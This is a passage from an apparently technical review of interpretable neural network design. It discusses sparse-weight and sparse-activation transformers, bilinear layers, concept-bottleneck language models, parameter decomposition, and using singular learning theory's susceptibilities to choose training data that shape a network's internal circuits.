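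The comparison shows that gradient descent does not always produce networks with separable parts. But each trained network had only one picture to reproduce, so a general rule about mouths or eyes would have helped it little. A network trained on thousands of skulls with open and closed mouths might well represent the mouth separately. Unlike the trained networks, the evolved ones also developed through many intermediate images that people selected. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a network can perform well without separable parts than that networks which generalise to varied data lack them.

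Even a well-organised function may not have one correct set of parts. A network can check whether an odd number of four facts are true by comparing the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then comparing the results. It could also start by comparing the first with the third and the second with the fourth. Both versions take three steps, give the same answers and generalise perfectly, so neither generalisation nor simplicity favours one over the other.

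Méloux and others (2025) found that looking inside a network does not always give a unique explanation of how it works. They trained very small networks on logical functions and listed every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. They suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. But a designer who wants to train a network in ready-made parts has to choose one set of parts, and would need some reason beyond generalisation for the choice.

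### Do different networks converge?

If most networks trained on similar data ended up with the same internal structure, it might not matter in practice that a network can be decomposed in many ways. Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the universal behaviours that a theory should explain. Researchers usually look for shared representations by giving two networks the same inputs and measuring how similar their activations are.

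Measures of similarity between networks can exaggerate how much they agree. One common measure is how well a weighted combination of one network's neurons can reproduce the activations of another. With 1,000 images and at least 1,000 neurons, the fit will usually be perfect even if the second set of activations is random noise, for the same reason that an overparameterised network can memorise random labels. A good fit is therefore informative only if it also holds on images not used for the fitting.

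Gröger and others (2026) found that several standard measures of similarity between networks' representations rise with the networks' width and depth, even when the representations have no real correspondence. They corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores obtained after shuffling the inputs. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of inputs then disappeared, but the networks still agreed about neighbours, meaning which inputs they represent as most similar to one another.

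Shared neighbours are evidence that different networks learn some of the same structure from their data, but they are weak evidence about whether those networks contain separable parts. Rotating a hidden layer, as in the section on implicit bias, keeps every input's neighbours the same but changes what each neuron responds to. Two networks can both place a photograph of a wolf near photographs of dogs but use different steps to do it.

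## Networks built to be readable without such a theory

Ordinary training does not reliably produce networks with separable parts, so some designers use trial and error to find restrictions that make the parts separate. Their results are the best evidence against the strong claim that building a readable network first requires a theory of generalisation.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

A weight of zero is a missing connection, and a network with few connections is easier to trace. Counting the threshold, the mixed spam filter has eight nonzero weights and the prize detector has three. A designer could therefore rule out the mixed filter by limiting networks to three nonzero weights, without knowing the relevant facts beforehand. This limit would still allow the link detector, which also has three.

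In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied such a limit to small transformers that predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and tightened the limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero in the sparsest networks. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

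They tested readability on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for a way to freeze as many of the network's units as possible at their average values while keeping the loss on the task low. The units left unfrozen formed the circuit for that task. When sparse and ordinary, dense networks had the same overall loss on code, the circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller. Removing only the units in a circuit severely damaged the network's performance on the task.

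The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages the output of a detector for opening brackets over the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give the same average as one in ten, so Gao and colleagues expected the network to misclassify long nested lists as flat. It did, and so did dense networks of similar ability. Knowing the circuit's parts let the researchers predict an error on new inputs, which is what a decomposition is supposed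 to make possible.

However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied by hand because the circuits seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The main components of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and would be hard to trace without a particular task in mind.

Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense networks of similar ability. Enlarging a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its performance and readability, but Gao and colleagues could not keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed both problems as unsolved.

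### Do the small circuits describe the network?

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on simple stories. Sparse networks again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search could also find circuits that the network did not use. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten units for choosing "he" or "she".

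A second test shows the same problem as the link detector and the prize detector. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", the pronoun matches the gender of the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender also gives the right pronoun, but this rule always fails when both names have the same gender. The full network was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it cannot have been relying on that rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found a circuit that got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong.

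Drori concludes that the flaw is in the search method rather than in sparse training. The search also froze unused units at zero instead of at their averages, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Even so, a small circuit that performs well on a task is weak evidence that the network performs the task the same way.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test individual weights without choosing a task. They remove a single weight, record where the network's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short rule describing those places. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule covers no more than half the text.

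In the network from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short description that reliably passed on text the language model had not seen. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse network trained on stories, 1.5% for a dense network with the same architecture and 0.4% for a small Pythia model. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights much more readable, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

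### Networks with few active neurons

Designers can instead keep all the connections and limit how many neurons are active at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, did this at Anthropic by changing the function that a layer's neurons apply:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

Each neuron's value is multiplied by its share of the total, so large values suppress small ones. The pattern (4, 0, 0, 0) stays almost the same, but (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This discourages spreading a feature over many neurons.

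The restriction also hurt performance as much as making the networks 30–50% smaller would. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the values and divides by their spread. But layer normalisation can undo the restriction. SoLU turns the spread-out pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) into roughly (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and layer normalisation then restores the original pattern. Superposition can therefore return through small activations that a person inspecting the neurons would probably overlook. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this when they examined neurons before and after the normalisation.

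Elhage and colleagues tested readability by showing evaluators the text that activated each neuron most strongly, without revealing which network the neuron came from. A neuron counted as readable if the evaluator could find, in a minute or two, one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In networks with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the proportion of readable neurons from about 35% to 60%. In a 64-layer network with 50 billion weights, the proportion rose only from 33% to 42%. They later lost confidence in the test because a neuron can have a single meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is less active.

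A codebook is a stricter limit. In *Codebook Features* (2023), Alex Tamkin and others replace a layer's output with the sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, so small leftover activations cannot get through. The entries are meant to be the readable parts, but a codebook does not by itself guarantee one meaning per entry, because a network could still store meanings in combinations of entries. With 10,000 entries and eight active at a time, there are about $10^{27}$ combinations.

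The clearest comparison with an ordinary network is in *Sparse Transformer*, for which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer language models on children's stories. In the sparse model, each feed-forward layer had 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active could contribute at any position. They had a language model describe 100 neurons and then use the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate those neurons.

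| Model | Neurons per layer | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 86.6% |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| Random guessing | – | 50% |

The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match the smaller dense model, but it was far more readable. This improvement came from the limit on active neurons, since the wide dense model did not share it. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the model's predicted word at least 95% of its original probability. However, the search chose each circuit to reproduce one prediction, so these tests do not show that the circuits would predict the model's behaviour on other inputs.

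### Layers that people can analyse from their weights

Other designers change the mathematics of a layer to make it easier to analyse. An ordinary neuron applies a function such as ReLU, which prevents people from combining the weights before and after it into one simple expression. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) studies bilinear layers, which instead multiply two weighted sums of the inputs:

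$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. Each output is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which standard algebra can rewrite as

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,(e_k\cdot x)^2$$

The directions $e_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and $\lambda_k$ gives the strength of each. Unless some of the strengths are equal, two researchers studying the same output will get the same directions from the weights alone, without choosing a data set or training a dictionary.

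But these directions need not be the parts that a person would choose. Suppose an output detects emails with both a link and a prize by computing $x_1x_2$. The method rewrites this as

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

Both sides are correct, but "link and prize" is easier to understand than the difference between two squares. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) report that a few readable directions often accounted for much of a layer's behaviour in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models, and that the models performed competitively. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that weight decay and added noise during training made the directions easier to interpret.

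*Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) combines simple algebra with sparse activation. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, in which a small selector network sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Schug shrinks each expert to one neuron with no ReLU and selects eight at a time in each of several parallel groups. After this selection, the rest of the layer is a linear map, so the chosen neurons and their strengths fully identify the calculation.

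In language models with up to 4 billion weights, this design matched or beat standard layers given the same amount of computing. Adding a ReLU to each expert worsened its performance. Schug studied readability only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, by looking for earlier tokens that had activated similar sets of neurons. The nearest matches for "dog" included other animals, and those for the name "Max" were mostly other names, but the matches for "wore" had no obvious connection. Swapping the selected neurons between sentences about different nouns had only a moderate effect on which adjective came next. The selector and the attention heads can still be hard to read.

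So readability does not always require extra computation, although this design needs many more weights in memory and may run slowly on current chips. Nobody has yet shown that its layers stay readable in a large model.

### Language models with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs has built Steerling-8B, a concept-bottleneck language model with 8 billion weights. According to the company's paper, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a transformer processes the text as usual, a concept layer rewrites the result as a weighted sum of concept directions, and the model predicts the next token from this sum alone.

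Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the resulting score for a token $y$ as

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept explains. If "football" contributes 2.1 to the score for "goal", removing that concept lowers the score by exactly 2.1. To obtain the concepts, Guide Labs extracted labels from millions of documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts and trained a separate model to mark where they occurred in over a trillion tokens of text.

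Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing for training. Those models also differed in their data and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the concept layer. To measure that effect, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer, using amounts of computing that varied a thousandfold. The layer caused a small loss in efficiency that did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of each output.

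This is strong evidence that a network can include a readable component without giving up much, but here that component is only the last step of the calculation. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The layer can show that "football" raised the score for "goal", but not how the transformer detected football. A concept's label can also be incomplete. In their example, a "sports" concept also encodes gender, though its numerical contribution would still be correct.

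A network that learned modular addition could similarly output concepts such as "even number" or "large sum" while its opaque layers do the calculation with waves. The concept layer would not show this method, even though the method may determine which new sums the network gets wrong.

### The case for simple models

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using readable models in such decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She pointed out that an explanation which always matched the original model could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, as Drori's circuits were on same-gender sentences.

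Rudin also disputed the idea that making a model readable usually makes it less accurate. Her main example was predicting whether someone will be arrested again. A few rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) explain in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* why this may happen often. Suppose a class contains a billion models, of which 1,000 are simple enough to read. If 1% of all the models are nearly as accurate as the best, and simple models are as likely to be among them as any others, then about ten of the readable models will be nearly as accurate as the best. If only one model in a billion is that accurate, probably none of the readable ones will be. The argument depends on the proportion of good models, which they call the Rashomon ratio, and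 on simple models being spread widely enough through the class. The ratio is hard to measure, but in their experiments on tables of data, different learning methods performed similarly when it was large.

This argument suits tables like Rudin's, whose columns already have meanings. Much of what determines an arrest is missing from the data, so many models reach about the same limited accuracy. Text and images have no such columns, and a single pixel carries almost no information about whether a picture shows a dog. Models also differ more in accuracy, with larger language models continuing to outperform smaller ones. For images, Rudin suggested networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but an ordinary network still has to determine which parts are similar.

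Another version of the argument may carry over, because a readable network does not have to compute a simpler function than an unreadable one. The prize detector and the mixed filter, for example, compute the same function. When Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained narrower dense layers to imitate their sparse layers, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. At least for children's stories, then, a readable network can behave much like an unreadable one if it is wider. The readable network still has thousands of neurons, so people can read its parts one at a time but cannot take in the whole model as they could a list of three rules.

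Madsen and colleagues note that two equally accurate models can give contradictory reasons for the same output. Giving both models the same fixed list of concepts makes their explanations easier to compare, but their opaque layers may still work differently.

### Theory, computing cost or the task?

The clearest obstacle to sparse weights is the computing time they take. Gao and colleagues explain that graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. One common chip does about 989 trillion operations per second this way and about 60 trillion in its other units, so skipping scattered zeros saves much less time than one might expect. Special chips would help, but they would need extra space for wiring that can connect any input to any output. To get around the problem, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with mappings that convert each network's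 activations into the other's. Changing how the sparse network represented the type of quotation mark could then make the dense one more likely to produce the other closing mark. They consider these results preliminary.

Schug's layers and the concept layer need little extra compute, yet researchers have not shown that people can follow the complete calculation in a capable model built with either, so compute cannot be the whole problem. The task itself may prevent this. Closing a string takes a few steps, whereas answering a medical question may take thousands that have no short summary. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, and a theory of generalisation would not shorten a calculation that is inherently long.

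Researchers have built these networks without the missing theory, but they have had to train them to find out which restrictions work. Elhage and colleagues discovered only after training that layer normalisation could let superposition back in, and only by training a 50-billion-weight model that the benefit shrank. Researchers have not yet shown that any of these networks is at once readable, about as capable as ordinary ones, and explained by its parts on new inputs, so none refutes the strong claim. The sparse story model comes closest, but researchers have yet to show that its circuits predict its behaviour on sentences not used to choose them.

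## Using theory to find and choose a network's parts

Trial and error with architectures does not reveal which parts an ordinary network already has, or how training data shape them. Two lines of research address these questions using ideas related to theories of generalisation. Parameter decomposition divides a trained network into parts using a criterion that favours short descriptions. Patterning uses singular learning theory to choose training data that favour one internal structure over another.

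### Splitting the weights

Because dictionaries describe activations and not weights, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the weights themselves into components. These components should add up to the network's weights and be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

The mixed spam filter shows how this can work. Its two neurons have six incoming weights, which are the sum of three components:

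$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&2\\1&0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&2\\0&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the neurons, and the columns are links, prizes and unknown senders. The link component adds the same amount to both neurons. The score subtracts one neuron from the other, so weakening or removing this component never changes the score. The same is true of the sender component. Only the prize component affects the score, and it is exactly the incoming weight that the prize detector uses.

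Splitting the filter by neuron works less well. For a message with only a link, removing both neurons leaves the score unchanged, but removing just one changes it by 1, so the filter needs both. The method therefore requires that the unneeded components can be removed in any combination, not only all at once. Over the eight kinds of message, the filter needs the prize component four times, but it needs the neurons 13 times in total, counting each neuron separately.

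### The objective, term by term

In a real network, a computer has to find the components. The latest version of the method, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, writes each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent, a matrix of rank 1. It detects one pattern, $v_c$, in the layer's input and adds another, $u_c$, to its output. Whatever the subcomponents miss goes into $\Delta$. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Leaving out averages, training minimises

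$$\beta_1 R_{\text{worst}} + \beta_2 R_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\sum_c g_c^{\,p} + \beta_4 F + \beta_5\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

where $p$ is a fixed power and the $\beta$s set the balance between the terms.

The two $R$ terms measure how much the model's predictions change when subcomponents lose some of their strength. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 keeps all its strength, while one with an importance of 0 may lose any amount. $R_{\text{random}}$ uses random amounts, and $R_{\text{worst}}$ uses the most damaging amounts an optimiser can find. The third term penalises importance, so that training protects as few subcomponents as possible.

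$F$ penalises frequent use, and the penalty grows slightly faster than the frequency. If one subcomponent does two unrelated jobs, each on four tokens, the penalty is $8\log_2 9$, or about 25. With a separate subcomponent for each job, the total would be $2\times4\log_2 5$, or about 19, so splitting the jobs lowers the penalty. The last term keeps the leftover weights small.

A dictionary can always become sparser by splitting a broad feature into narrower ones. Here, splitting would usually backfire, because the narrower features that a token did not need would often stay on and distort the output.

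### From toy networks to a language model

Braun and colleagues tested their original version on small networks whose parts they thought they knew. In a network that squeezed five features into two numbers, they found five components with almost exactly the right directions, though about 10% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and they split both its incoming and outgoing weights into roughly one component per function. But Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), who introduced the random weakening in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, found that the outgoing weights formed a single large component. They attribute the earlier split to a setting that fixed in advance how many components could be active. Such a mistake would be hard to notice in a larger network, where nobody knows the right answer.

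Christensen and Smith (2025) extended the method to transformers and found subcomponents in the small version of GPT-2 for concepts such as golf and basketball. Bushnaq and colleagues then split 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into subcomponents. On average, about 205 of the roughly 10,000 active subcomponents mattered for each token. The table shows how well the model predicts text when it runs on the subcomponents alone. The last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that had been used when it reached the same loss.

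| Subcomponents used | Loss | Training compute matched |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Less important ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The subcomponents together reproduce the model well, but a person who studies only the important ones is studying a considerably worse model. The supposedly unimportant ones can also matter. When an optimiser had 20 steps to find the most damaging way to weaken them, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. With 320 steps it was 40.2, and the predictions were nothing like the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how well a good decomposition must resist such attacks, since an adversary can add up many tiny effects that would never coincide in practice.

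When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas dictionary methods used nearly every feature they were given. The subcomponents also crossed architectural boundaries. One pair directed attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, which a person examining one head at a time could easily miss.

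In an online post, the method's developers called it "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But a commenter on the post doubted that the method could yet separate two circuits that are both active on much of the data, although separating them would in theory lower the training loss.

### A criterion more than a theory

Parameter decomposition relies on the plausible idea that a good division gives a short description of the weights in use on each input, rather than on a theory of generalisation. The Occam bound is also tighter for shorter descriptions, but these are descriptions of the whole function, and the bound does not imply that these subcomponents are what makes a network generalise. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of a subcomponent's simplicity, and that rank and frequency of use are only stand-ins.

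Braun and colleagues' work has a looser connection with singular learning theory, since they also look for weights that can vary freely, but on only some inputs, not all the data. They suggested that a version of the local learning coefficient might measure a component's simplicity regardless of how the network is divided into layers, but the later versions of their method do not use it.

The criterion also can't make up for missing data. Suppose we split the mixed filter using only its original training messages, in which links and prizes always appear together. A component that connects links to the first neuron would then do as well as the prize component, because we can split the remaining weights into pieces that never affect the score on those messages. The components would still add up to the filter's weights, but anyone who relied on the link component would wrongly predict that the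 filter lets through a message that mentions only a prize.

Even a correct decomposition divides a network into parts only after training. Braun and colleagues also hoped to design networks that are already divided, perhaps into many small experts that span several layers, but left this to future work.

### Do the geometry and the circuits agree?

If singular learning theory is to identify a network's parts, its measurements should agree with the effects of removing them. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, checked this in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They first used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets. Then they measured the loss around each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers at 154 points in training.

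When the loss became more sensitive to a component's weights, removing that component usually did more damage too. The median correlation between the two changes was 0.51, but much of it reflected a trend across the whole model. The correlation also came from ordinary curvature, which researchers can measure without singular learning theory. Some other measurements were more specific to individual components.

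The usual way of estimating the local learning coefficient did not work at this scale. With standard settings, the sampler moved weights by several times their size and changed the model's predictions. When Ji and colleagues kept the sampler close enough to the original weights to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only that constraint.

### Working backwards from structure to data

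A different problem is finding training data that will produce a chosen structure. In *Patterning*, George Wang and Daniel Murfet treat this as interpretability in reverse. They start from susceptibilities, which *Structural Inference* (2025) used to study small language models. A susceptibility measures how much some property of a network's structure, such as the local learning coefficient of one attention head, would change if a certain kind of data became slightly more common. Researchers can estimate it without retraining the network for each kind of data, by sampling weights near the trained ones and checking how the loss on that data varies with the property.

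For small changes, the responses add up:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh$$

Here $dh$ lists the changes in the data, $d\mu$ lists the resulting changes in structure, and $\chi$ is the table of susceptibilities. To choose the data, we decide on $d\mu$ and solve for $dh$. Suppose that structures A and B respond to two kinds of data as follows:

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \chi^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

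Each row corresponds to a structure, and $dh$ gives the change in each kind of data as a fraction of its usual amount. To raise A by 1 and leave B alone, we multiply $\chi^{-1}$ by $(1, 0)$, which gives $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13)$, so we add two thirds more of the first kind of data and remove a third of the second. A rises by $2\times\tfrac23-\tfrac13=1$, and the two effects on B cancel.

Now suppose the two structures respond almost alike:

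$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix}1.01&0.99\\0.99&1.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The solution becomes $(25.25, -24.75)$, which is impossible because it requires removing more of the second kind than there is. Removing all of it and doubling the first kind would move A and B apart by only 0.04. Small errors also matter more. If B's true response to the first kind is 1.00 instead of 0.99, the calculated change would shift B by about 0.25 instead of leaving it unchanged. An error of the same size in the earlier example would shift B by less than 0.01.

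If every entry is 1, no inverse exists and these data cannot separate the structures. Wang and Murfet use the pseudo-inverse, which gives the closest achievable result. In this case, it would raise both A and B by one half.

### Speeding up and blocking a circuit

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. Susceptibilities linked the circuit to a pattern in the data, mostly phrases repeated from earlier in the text. They retrained the model with the loss on the most strongly linked tokens multiplied by 0, 1, 2 or 4, with four random starts for each multiplier. Multiplying by 0 almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming. Higher multipliers made it form sooner, and a multiplier of 4 often produced three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

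Anyone who knows what an induction circuit does could guess that it needs repeated phrases, so the more impressive result is that the measurements identified them. The measurements took about 500 times as much computing as training the model. The changes also had side effects. The models with ordinary weighting had the lowest loss on the original data, and suppressing the circuit altered how the model responded to numbers and parts of words.

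Susceptibilities can also reveal structure that people were not looking for. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used them to find signs that the same model counts consecutive spaces. When Wang and Murfet shortened the runs of spaces in the training text, this structure largely lost its order. A similar structure appeared for closing braces when they added long runs of them. But they chose these changes by hand, without inverting any responses.

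### Selecting one of two algorithms

The harder experiment used small transformers trained to classify whether brackets are properly nested. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so counting brackets worked as well as checking the nesting. The two algorithms give different answers only on sequences excluded from the training data, such as a closing bracket followed by an opening one.

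Both algorithms fit the training data perfectly, so a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet wanted data that would lower the coefficient for nesting by some amount $\epsilon$ and raise the one for counting by the same amount. Let $\chi^N$ and $\chi^E$ be the lists of responses to each training example for nesting and for counting. If the two lists have the same length as vectors, their formula reduces to

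$$dh = 2\epsilon\,\frac{\chi^E-\chi^N}{\lVert\chi^E-\chi^N\rVert^2}$$

The method gives more weight to examples that make counting more complex relative to nesting. If the difference between the two algorithms' responses is half as large, the data has to change twice as much.

Wang and Murfet examined the examples with the largest differences and found two recognisable types. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two extra brackets of one kind, and when read from the start, they tend to spend longer with more closing than opening brackets so far. Wang and Murfet then generated more of each type and trained 100 models on each version of the data. A model that checks nesting gets all the excluded sequences right, and one that counts gets them all wrong.

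| Training data | Average accuracy on excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" sequences | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" sequences | 49.7% |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" sequences shifted models towards nesting, as intended. They were supposed to do this by raising the coefficient for counting, but they lowered both coefficients, and the one for nesting fell more. Wang and Murfet suspect that the changes were too large for the linear approximation to hold. In the "almost nested" data, for instance, they had replaced more than a third of the negative examples.

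They did this with training examples on which the two algorithms agree, so a developer might be able to use the method without labelled examples that distinguish them. However, Wang and Murfet used the sequences excluded from training to find out which of their existing models counted and which checked nesting. With labels for those sequences, they could have directly ruled out counting by adding them to the training data.

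Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) made a similar prediction outside language in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. Their transformer, with 15 million weights, learned to generate grids in which occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. They predicted from its susceptibilities that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. When they retrained the model on data weighted towards sparse grids, it learned the rule faster.

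*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the link between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent a central open question, so it is still unclear whether the theory explains these successes.

### From choosing an algorithm to making it readable

The bracket experiment changed which rule the models followed but did not test whether their parts became easier to understand. A model that checks nesting could still do so with neurons that mix several meanings. Choosing the prize detector over the mixed filter is a different problem, because the two give the same answer on every message. Their weights differ, so their susceptibilities might differ too, and some change in the data might favour the readable filter. Wang and Murfet did not test such a case, and if the two filters responded almost identically to changes in the data, the required change could be impossibly large.

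Researchers have begun to take these measurements in larger models. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found that a Pythia model with 14 million weights responds to hundreds of recognisable patterns in text, from the ends of sentences to mathematical notation. Wang and Murfet expect the compute needed to measure susceptibilities to grow more slowly with model size than the compute needed for training.

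A convincing test at larger scale would start with a structure that researchers had identified by other means, such as parameter decomposition. They would predict which data should strengthen it, by how much, and which other structures should stay the same. They would then retrain a capable model on that data from several random starts and compare the results with those from data chosen by hand or by a simpler method with the same computing budget. Removing the structure from the retrained models would show whether they relied on it. If the goal were readability, the retrained models would also have to perform about as well as the originals with fewer or simpler parts. People who studied those parts would have to predict the models' answers on new inputs more accurately than people who studied the originals.
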